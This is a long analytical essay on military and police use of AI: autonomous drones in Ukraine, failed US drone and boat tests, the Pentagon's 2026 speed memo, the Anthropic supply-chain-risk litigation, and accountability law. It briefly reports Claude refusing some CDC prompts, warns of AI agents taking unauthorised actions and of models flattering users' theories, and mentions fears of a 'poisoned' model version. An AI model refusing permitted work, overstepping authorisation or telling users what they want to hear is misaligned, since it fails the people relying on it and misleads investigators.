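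Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If this works, the next drone may find no target, or it may select a different one that nobody can predict.

Very little is known about other victims. The UN's human rights monitors counted at least 2,957 civilians killed and 17,218 injured in Ukraine in the first ten months of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN* (2026), but that count does not separate casualties of autonomous weapons from the rest. *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Фещук, 2026), an article on a Russian state news site, claims that Hornets use AI to target civilian buses. It gives no evidence, and the drone designer it quotes says only that the software could hit one.

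There is no published case from this war of an autonomous drone hitting friendly troops, although experts expect the problem. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one said that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could make an error and threaten its own side or civilians. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety. When jamming cuts the video, the pilot may never see what the drone hit, and the explosion destroys much of the evidence. For a case to become public, an army would need to film the impact with a second drone and then publish its own mistake.

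In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had used drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the makers had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link to an operator. It didn't establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target in that fighting, or that one killed anybody, though the case is often described as the first time an autonomous weapon attacked people. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the Kargu only as deployed.

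### American boats and drones that failed in tests

In July 2025 the US Navy ran a test off California to demonstrate its leading autonomous boats. One stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another ran into it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters. Weeks earlier, a boat made by BlackSea Technologies had suddenly accelerated while being towed, capsizing the towing boat and throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the outside software controlling them.

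The Navy had bought boats before the software was reliable, committing at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was producing dozens a month. The failures led the Pentagon to indefinitely pause a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of control software. Buying early can make sense if engineers can install better software later, and a boat on a test range isn't yet making life-or-death decisions. But buying early also leaves the Navy with a growing fleet and a reason to use it. Ukraine's attack boats, which have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet, are mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each.

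The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) described similar setbacks at Anduril, an American weapons start-up. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reported that in May 2025 more than a dozen boats using the company's Lattice software stopped automatically because they had not followed their instructions. Stopping is usually a safe way to fail, though the Navy's collision two months later began with a stalled boat. In August a mechanical failure damaged the engine of the Fury, an unmanned fighter, and another drone crashed in Oregon and started a fire. Reuters reported that the company's Altius attack drones had crashed twice in Air Force tests that November, once after falling 2.4 kilometres.

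Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, called the incidents Reuters had documented "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. DroneXL (2025) reported that she said Altius had logged more than 2,000 hours in tests and deployments but gave no success rate. The company called failures "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process". Semafor's *Anduril CEO* agreed, saying that if the worst criticism of Anduril is that its products sometimes fail in testing, "it's doing very well".

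As the V-22 showed, skipping tests can cost lives, so a company is right to test empty drones on a range even if some crash. But this defence works only if customers wait for the results, and the most important test of Anduril's Altius drones took place in combat in Ukraine. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* says Ukraine received about 100 of them in 2023. Razom UA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that the SBU, Ukraine's security service, stopped using them in 2024 because Russian jamming cut their links and they missed their targets. Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets.

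The Pentagon's behaviour is harder to judge. On the day the crash reports appeared, it announced a contract worth up to $50 million for Altius testing and training support, according to Mid Bay News. A careful buyer would pay for more tests, but the training support suggests that the Pentagon also expected troops to use the drone.

The experience of Skydio, an American maker of reconnaissance drones, is better evidence that deploying a system can help it mature. Its X2 had been designed to US military requirements from the early 2010s, and Russian jamming defeated it in 2022. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times over the next two years and built a model that could resist jamming. Learning this way is easier to defend for a drone that only carries a camera, because when it fails, its users mostly lose information.

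Altius may have improved too. OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the drones hit every target in live-fire tests at sea, but it omits how many Taiwan fired. If Taiwan fired 20, a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below about 15%. A ship on open water is also easier to pick out than a camouflaged truck, and hitting every target doesn't show that the drone would avoid hitting a fishing boat.

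## The Pentagon's order to deploy faster, and its dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to deploy AI faster. In a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, he told senior leaders that "speed wins". He wrote that they must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A model is imperfectly aligned if it sometimes does things its users did not intend.

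Nobody has measured either of these risks, and the balance between them surely depends on the job. Hegseth launched seven "pace-setting projects" and gave each six months to show users a first result. One gives AI models to three million civilian and military staff, most of whom will never choose a target. Another develops AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps that lead from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth applied the same preference for speed to both projects, even though a badly chosen target can kill a family and a bad summary usually wastes only an afternoon.

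### What each measure rewards

Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange with vendors to get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release, and to make this a "primary procurement criterion". This gives a company that can deliver in 30 days an advantage over one that wants 90 days for tests. A tester who finds something worrying on day 28 has to argue for missing the deadline, although the order doesn't require commanders to use every new model for targeting on day 30.

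He also wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers" to a list of things that includes data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation, and ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". That ending implies that testing is itself one of the obstacles, and I expect an official in a hurry to read it that way. Read literally, the order could also mean removing whatever slows the testers down, which would be welcome.

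A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not in statute. Project leaders delayed by a requirement are the people most likely to bring cases to it. Hegseth created no equivalent body that can add a test or postpone a launch.

Officials also rank many of the department's AI projects by "speed and impact" and report progress every month. Suppose one project leader fields a tool after 30 days and another spends 90 days testing first. The first ranks higher on speed for two months, and a fault that appears in the sixth month comes too late to change those rankings. Impact could include wrong flags and mistaken strikes, but these take much longer to count than launches. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions, but people may use a bad system heavily because they trust it too much.

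Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI now risk losing funding. Evaluators need some of those exercises to measure how many mistakes a staff makes when it plans strikes without AI.

### What the law still requires

The board cannot waive an act of Congress, and federal law still requires major weapon programmes to complete operational testing in realistic conditions before full production. But Congress wrote this rule with aircraft, ships and missiles in mind. A language model that the department licenses and replaces every few months may never count as a major weapon programme. Many of the rules that cover military AI, including the directive on autonomous weapons, are department policy, so on a literal reading the board could waive them.

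Weapon programmes may also be able to get round the law. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, test officials feared that the services could avoid some required tests by buying through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition.

### A smaller test office

The office that oversees operational testing had already lost about half its staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it previously had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100 civilian posts, so the two counts probably cover different groups of staff.

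Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hampered rapid deployment, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, some of it outside their expertise. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff told GAO that the cuts had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", meaning faults nobody had recorded.

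The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after years of ranging between 237 and 266, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee some. By DefenseScoop's staff figures, each civilian employee's average load still rose from about 3.2 programmes to 5.8.

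Senator Elizabeth Warren told Hegseth in a letter that the cuts would lead to service members' deaths (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The department also reportedly reduced its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 staff to nine. Both cuts removed people whose jobs included finding reasons to delay or change a plan.

### The case for speed

The department's procurement is too slow. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years in 2019. A language model would be obsolete long before then. Programme officials often attribute delays to problems found in testing, but skipping the tests would leave those problems for troops to discover while using the equipment.

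The best argument for the 30-day rule is that models improve quickly. If a better model comes out every four months and testing takes three, troops have the newest one for only one month in four. With a one-month limit, they have it for three months in four. But they could keep using the previous model during testing, so while they wait they would miss only the new model's improvements over it.

Hegseth also wants the military to learn by giving operators AI, collecting their feedback within days and sending out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Skydio improved its reconnaissance drone in much this way in Ukraine. Feedback works well when users can see the failure, as they can when jamming brings down a drone, but badly when a wrong answer looks right to them. The officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab would have had no error to report until after the missiles landed.

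### Is anyone ahead?

Hegseth's willingness to accept more risk depends heavily on the idea that the United States is in a race it could lose. But the public part of his memorandum gives no evidence that a rival is ahead or fielding AI faster. It names no rival country or system, and he wrote that the military must "build on its lead over our adversaries". The classified annexes may contain such evidence.

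Delaying deployment to do more testing is less risky for a country that is ahead than for one that is behind. Waiting two more months would shrink the first country's lead, but the same delay might cause the second to lose a battle. The country that is ahead still needs to move quickly, since rivals can catch up.

In Ukraine, Russia routinely uses target lock and has launched drones that apparently pick their own targets. That is a good reason for American forces to develop drones and jammers quickly, but it doesn't show that they need each new language model within a month. Showing that would require evidence that rival military staffs plan operations with language models and gain an advantage by updating them faster. Rivals can also read the memorandum and may cut their own testing in response, which is the "race to the bottom" that Scharre feared.

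### Two limits on Claude

Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, was already resisting this demand. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute in detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means. The Pentagon did not at first treat the limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret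 clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

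Amodei's point about weapons is the manufacturer's own argument against premature deployment. Outsiders have little evidence to check it against. The Vals test described earlier, in which a newer Claude model often marked the Minab school as a military target, is consistent with his claim but covered only satellite photographs. His limits were narrow, though, and didn't prevent the military from using Claude within Maven, where people approve the targets.

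On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later noted that using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the label would treat it as a danger to national security.

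Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments that relied on them up to six months to comply. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He issued the formal designation on 3 March.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's July statement that its contracts permit no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no "high-stakes automated decisions". If so, the department accepted limits from OpenAI that sound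 much like the ones it had rejected from Anthropic. The wording may explain why. Anthropic's limits also covered lawful uses, whereas a ban on what the law already forbids would place no new restriction on the department. It isn't clear from OpenAI's summary which kind of limit it agreed to.

### What each side argued

The department's case was about who controls a weapon in wartime. Trump and Hegseth said that decisions about military operations belong to the commander-in-chief, not to technology executives. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

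Government lawyers pointed out that in 2025 Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An unexpected refusal in the middle of an operation could also kill people. Writing for a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product.

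Anthropic replied that it understood that military decisions belonged to the department, and that it had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei confirmed that the company did not object to the operation its executive had asked about. He said the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", which a developer may well understand better than its customer. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. The department could therefore have obtained unrestricted AI elsewhere without punishing Anthropic.

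I think the department was entitled to refuse a product with conditions it disliked, and Anthropic to refuse to sell without them. The lawsuits were about what the government did beyond ending the contract.

### Two courts and two definitions

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the second designation during what it called "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws and rulings differ.

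| Question | Judge Lin, August | D.C. Circuit majority, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under this law? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts? | Sabotage or other hostile subversion | Also manipulating how a product works, whatever the motive |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
| Did it owe Anthropic a chance to respond first? | Yes | No, a chance afterwards was enough |
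| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |

Lin doubted that the government really feared sabotage. Two days after Michael described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat", he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down Claude once the military had installed it.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the installed model. The D.C. Circuit majority found it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory send updates. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that the department reasonably feared it might block tasks the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*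 (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant under this law.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor that enforced limits the government disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. This could discourage companies from writing their products' known weaknesses into contracts. They could still publish their test results, but without a contractual limit, the buyer alone would decide whether to heed the warning.

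The two laws use different definitions, so the rulings can both be right about what the laws mean, but they conflict on why the government acted. Neither ruling requires the department to buy Claude, and the courts didn't have to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably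 agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What testers can learn in 30 days

The government's arguments in court also weaken the case for its own deadline. Michael called Claude a "black box" that could contain hidden biases, and government lawyers warned that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. At a hearing in May, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded that Claude's technology is no riskier than any other black-box model. If so, the models that replace Claude are unpredictable too, and the department has good reason to test every new version thoroughly.

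Developers have to train a new model to replace one like Claude, rather than updating it as they would ordinary software. An error rate measured on the old model may not apply to the new one, so testers have to start again.

The department and outside cloud companies tested each new version of Claude before the department approved it for operations. They gave the model prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its answers with people's answers and with a baseline. Testers can automate much of this and run thousands of prompts overnight.

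Testing a model together with the people who use it takes much longer. By the rule of thumb given earlier, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show that an error rate is below one in a thousand. If each trial is a one-hour exercise for one officer, testing one task in one set of conditions would occupy about 19 officers full-time for a month. Some failures, such as reviewers growing careless or an enemy learning to deceive the model, may appear only after months of use, however many officers take part.

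The department could avoid much of this problem by releasing new models for office work within 30 days but not using them for targeting until testers had finished. The memorandum would allow this, but its monthly rankings give project leaders little reason to wait.

Developers run their own tests before the 30 days begin, since the deadline counts from public release. These tests can catch serious faults, but they could miss one, such as an AI agent's tendency to do things its users had not authorised. The Pentagon's testers would then have about a month to find a fault that could be very dangerous in military planning.

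The ban on Claude created another deadline. In March the department gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Lin's order temporarily suspended this requirement, but Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials still planned to move all classified AI work to other models by October. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and costly review of each system that used Claude. Such a review could also have shown which tasks depended most on Claude, and so where its replacement most needed testing.

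## Who answers for a failure, and what law requires before use

Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. If an army used such a model anyway and it killed the wrong people, most of us would want somebody to answer for the deaths. Some philosophers argue that when a machine has learned its own behaviour, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

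### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in a 2004 article, "The responsibility gap". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A learning machine acts on patterns it has found in data. Nobody wrote these patterns, and they can change as it keeps learning.
3. Its maker and its operator therefore can't always predict or control what it does.
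4. When it causes a harm they couldn't have predicted, neither of them is to blame.
5. The machine isn't to blame either, because it isn't a moral agent.
6. So nobody is to blame.

In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that armies shouldn't use weapons that choose their own targets. He thought a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for each wrongful death, and he considered whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could. In his view, a programmer who warned the army that the weapon might hit the wrong people isn't responsible when it does, because the army accepted that risk. The commander sent the weapon but didn't pick the target, and blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon's choices become harder to predict. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer.

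The usual reply to the responsibility gap is that commanders and buyers are responsible for choosing the system. This is a good reply, because people can foresee an error rate even when they can't foresee a particular error. If an officer knows that a system names the wrong person 10% of the time and approves 1,000 strikes on its advice, he can expect about 100 mistakes, though he can't tell which ones. If he doesn't know the rate because nobody measured it, we can also blame him for choosing to act without knowing it. The responsibility gap is therefore a poor excuse for deploying an immature system.

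It better describes what happens when a thoroughly tested system fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Medicine and engineering have such accidents, and societies often compensate the victims without finding a culprit. Someone who shares Sparrow's view could answer that compensation isn't enough when a state has deliberately sent a weapon to kill.

A more common problem is that many people each contributed to the harm in a small way. In the Israeli officers' account of Lavender, different people trained the software, approved its use, set the threshold and spent 20 seconds reviewing each name, so each can blame the others. An army could prevent much of this by naming, before deployment, one person who answers for the decision to use the system.

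### Who gets the blame in practice

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed that the nearest operator often takes the blame for a failure he had little control over, while the technology keeps its reputation. She compared the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The Florida sheriff's office that runs the state's face-search system similarly said that only an officer who ignored his training could be liable for Robert Dillon's arrest.

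Elish's pattern has exceptions. The US military, for example, disciplined nobody for the Patriot shootdowns. Operators can also deserve some of the blame. The Reno officer who arrested Jason Killinger was holding a valid driving licence that contradicted the alert.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) responds to speculation that Claude caused the school strike in Minab. She worries that people will blame the software and overlook the institution that used it. She points out that American forces had made similar mistakes before. A 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

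In 2022 the Pentagon began an effort to reduce civilian harm, with a plan and about 166 new staff, but it abandoned the effort under Pete Hegseth. If the public blames the software, the Pentagon can replace it and leave the flawed process unchanged.

Crootof is right about who should answer for a failure, but investigators still need to know what the software did. She attributes the 1988 *Vincennes* shootdown to automation bias, saying the Aegis system labelled an airliner with a fighter's icon and the crew believed it. Kahn and colleagues say the system identified the plane correctly and the crew rejected the identification. Teaching crews to question the display would help if Crootof's account is correct, but could make things worse if Kahn and colleagues' account is.

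*AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, a 2026 essay by Vagle, argues that AI can help a whole police department avoid blame. Agnotology is the study of how people deliberately produce ignorance. Vagle thinks AI tools produce it by giving one confident answer without showing how they reached it. Officers then stop looking for other answers and treat the tool as an unbiased expert. When the tool is wrong, they can blame a machine that nobody can hold to account. Vagle calls this an "accountability sink". He also warns that language models tend to agree with their users, so an officer who asks about a theory may get support for it whether or not it is true.

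Vagle's main example, the arrest of Angela Lipps, supports his point about deference better than his point about hidden workings. Anyone could have asked where she had been on the day of the thefts without knowing how the software worked. Vagle also attributes the arrest to West Fargo's police in some places and Fargo's in others, although a Fargo detective sought the warrant. He concedes that automation can sometimes increase accountability, as some policing organisations claim. For instance, a log of face searches would give a defence lawyer a record to examine, which a detective's hunch would not.

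### Where a wrongful arrest claim can fail

People wrongly arrested in the United States can sue under Section 1983, a federal law that lets them claim damages from officials who violate their constitutional rights. Being innocent isn't enough to win, because an arrest requires probable cause, and an officer can have probable cause to arrest the wrong person. In *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), the Supreme Court rejected the claim of a Texas man who spent several days in jail because his brother had used his identity.

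The claim is even harder to win if a judge signed a warrant. The plaintiff usually has to show that the officer lied or recklessly left out something important, or that the application was so weak that no reasonable officer would have relied on it. A witness's identification can be enough for probable cause, which is why Porcha Woodruff lost her case in Detroit.

Even if an arrest was unconstitutional, qualified immunity protects the officer unless the law was already clear enough for any reasonable officer to know that. Since 2009, judges have been free to grant immunity without deciding whether the officer violated the Constitution. This can leave the law on a new technology unsettled for years. One judge dismisses a case because no court has ruled on the software, and the next judge has no ruling to rely on either. The judge in Alain Osorio's Kentucky case avoided this by ruling on the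 constitutional question.

Cities don't have qualified immunity, but they aren't automatically liable for what their officers do. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the plaintiff must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training meets that test only if it amounts to deliberate indifference to people's rights, and courts usually want evidence that the city ignored a pattern of similar violations.

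The test for holding a public office liable for failing to train its staff is demanding. John Thompson spent 14 years on death row in Louisiana after prosecutors hid evidence. He sued the New Orleans prosecutor's office over its training, pointing out that courts had overturned four other convictions there over hidden evidence in the decade before his trial. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled against him because the violations in those cases weren't similar enough to the one in his case.

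A police department that keeps no record of its false matches makes it harder for anyone to prove a pattern. Lipps and Killinger could argue instead that the need for training was so obvious that they don't have to prove a pattern. The Supreme Court's example of an obvious need is teaching armed officers when they may shoot. A court would have to decide whether the need to teach detectives to corroborate a face match is similarly obvious.

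The remaining possible defendant is the vendor. Vagle quotes the maker of the software in the Lipps case as saying that "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required". This is good advice, but it also gives the vendor a legal defence, since it can argue that the officer who skipped the corroboration caused the arrest. If the officer has immunity and the victim can't prove a pattern against the city, the victim may get nothing from the officer, the city or the vendor.

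### Where a claim fails after a strike

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use. A court doesn't have to find an individual guilty first, so in theory this closes much of the responsibility gap that philosophers describe. But the state must have broken a rule, and Crootof points out that an accident may not break one. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If they did that and were still wrong, the strike may have been lawful. The UN mission's finding that the United States did not take those steps in the Minab case is therefore serious.

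Victims still have no easy way to enforce the rule. Only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice, and the other state must have accepted the court's jurisdiction. Iran sued there over the *Vincennes* shootdown, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. Crootof writes that neither international nor domestic law provides a remedy for accidental civilian harm, and she has long argued for schemes to compensate the victims.

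A lack of intent can also prevent prosecution. Crootof accepts that nobody should be criminally liable for a wartime act if nobody acted wilfully, but she says this creates a loophole for accidents. After the 2015 strike in Afghanistan, the US military disciplined about 16 people but charged none with a crime because it considered their errors unintentional.

Some international tribunals have treated recklessness as sufficient for certain war crimes. Under that standard, a commander who used a targeting system without finding out how often it was wrong might be convicted. Under a stricter test he would probably escape conviction, because he could say he believed each target was a fighter. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but software isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime.

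Military secrecy makes recklessness hard to prove. The evidence would include test results, staff warnings and logs of what the software displayed, all of which the military controls. It did not release the result of its review of the drone attack near Barisha, and its Minab inquiry remains unpublished. In American courts, the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and excluding it can end a lawsuit.

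Manufacturers have their own defenses against lawsuits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. Contractors also have protection against claims that arise from combat. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of the passengers whom the *Vincennes* had killed, including their claims against companies that had helped build Aegis. Courts have disagreed about whether this protection extends to contractors who disobey military instructions.

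*Boyle* might not protect the developer of a commercial language model, since the government can hardly approve precise specifications for behaviour that the developer itself can't specify. The disclosure condition gives contractors a reason to report known faults, but after Anthropic's experience they also have a reason not to write those faults into a contract as limits on use.

### Reviewing a weapon before use

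Because victims have so little chance of redress afterwards, checks before use matter more. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

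Article 36 prescribes no tests and sets no acceptable error rate, and states don't have to publish their reviews. A careful lawyer would want field data before deciding whether a learned system can tell soldiers from civilians, but another could approve it based on the vendor's figures. States can also argue that software such as Lavender or Maven is not a weapon because it only recommends targets, but using it to choose whom to bomb looks a lot like a method of warfare, which Article 36 also covers.

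The Pentagon has a more specific rule, Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement and comply with the laws of war, as summarised in Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. It doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Realistic tests must show that a weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts, and the weapon must be tested again after the system changes. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

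The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and the review doesn't apply to certain supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles. Because the directive governs weapons, it also largely leaves out platforms that recommend targets.

The directive may change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, according to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Whoever rewrites it is working under Hegseth's January order to remove "blockers" to faster deployment.

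### Rules for federal agencies and European police

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as identifying criminal suspects. Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place, including pre-deployment tests that reflect expected real-world results, an impact assessment, trained operators, continuing monitoring and a way for people to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

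These rules exempt national security systems and don't bind local police. They could cover a federal investigator who runs a face search, but not the Fargo detective who arrested Lipps based on one.

The European Union's AI Act covers police forces as well as companies, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could build a system like Lavender without meeting any of the Act's requirements. If a police force later used the same software to find suspects, the Act would apply.

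The EU AI Act allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve the use in advance. These limits took effect in February 2025.

The Act classes many other police tools as high-risk, including face searches of stored images and some software that assesses a person's risk of offending. Developers of high-risk systems must test them against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and state each system's accuracy in its instructions. The systems must keep logs. Police forces must assign trained people to oversee each system, and assess its effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

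Police also may not make a decision that has adverse legal consequences for someone based solely on a search of stored images. Normally two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though a country's law can exempt its police from this requirement. The ban on relying solely on the search is the better safeguard, because the same lookalike can fool both people.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were supposed to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July and postponed the duties for police tools to 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act doesn't require a police force to find out how accurate its stored-image search is.

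### The UN talks after the November review conference

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but decisions there require consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block an agreement. At the 2021 review conference, the United States, Russia, India and Israel did the most to prevent negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

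On 4 September 2026, an expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In a transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended. It includes a system that receives a category of target and selects on its own which objects to attack. On that reading, it would include the Russian drones that searched for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, but probably not a drone that only completes an attack on a truck its pilot chose.

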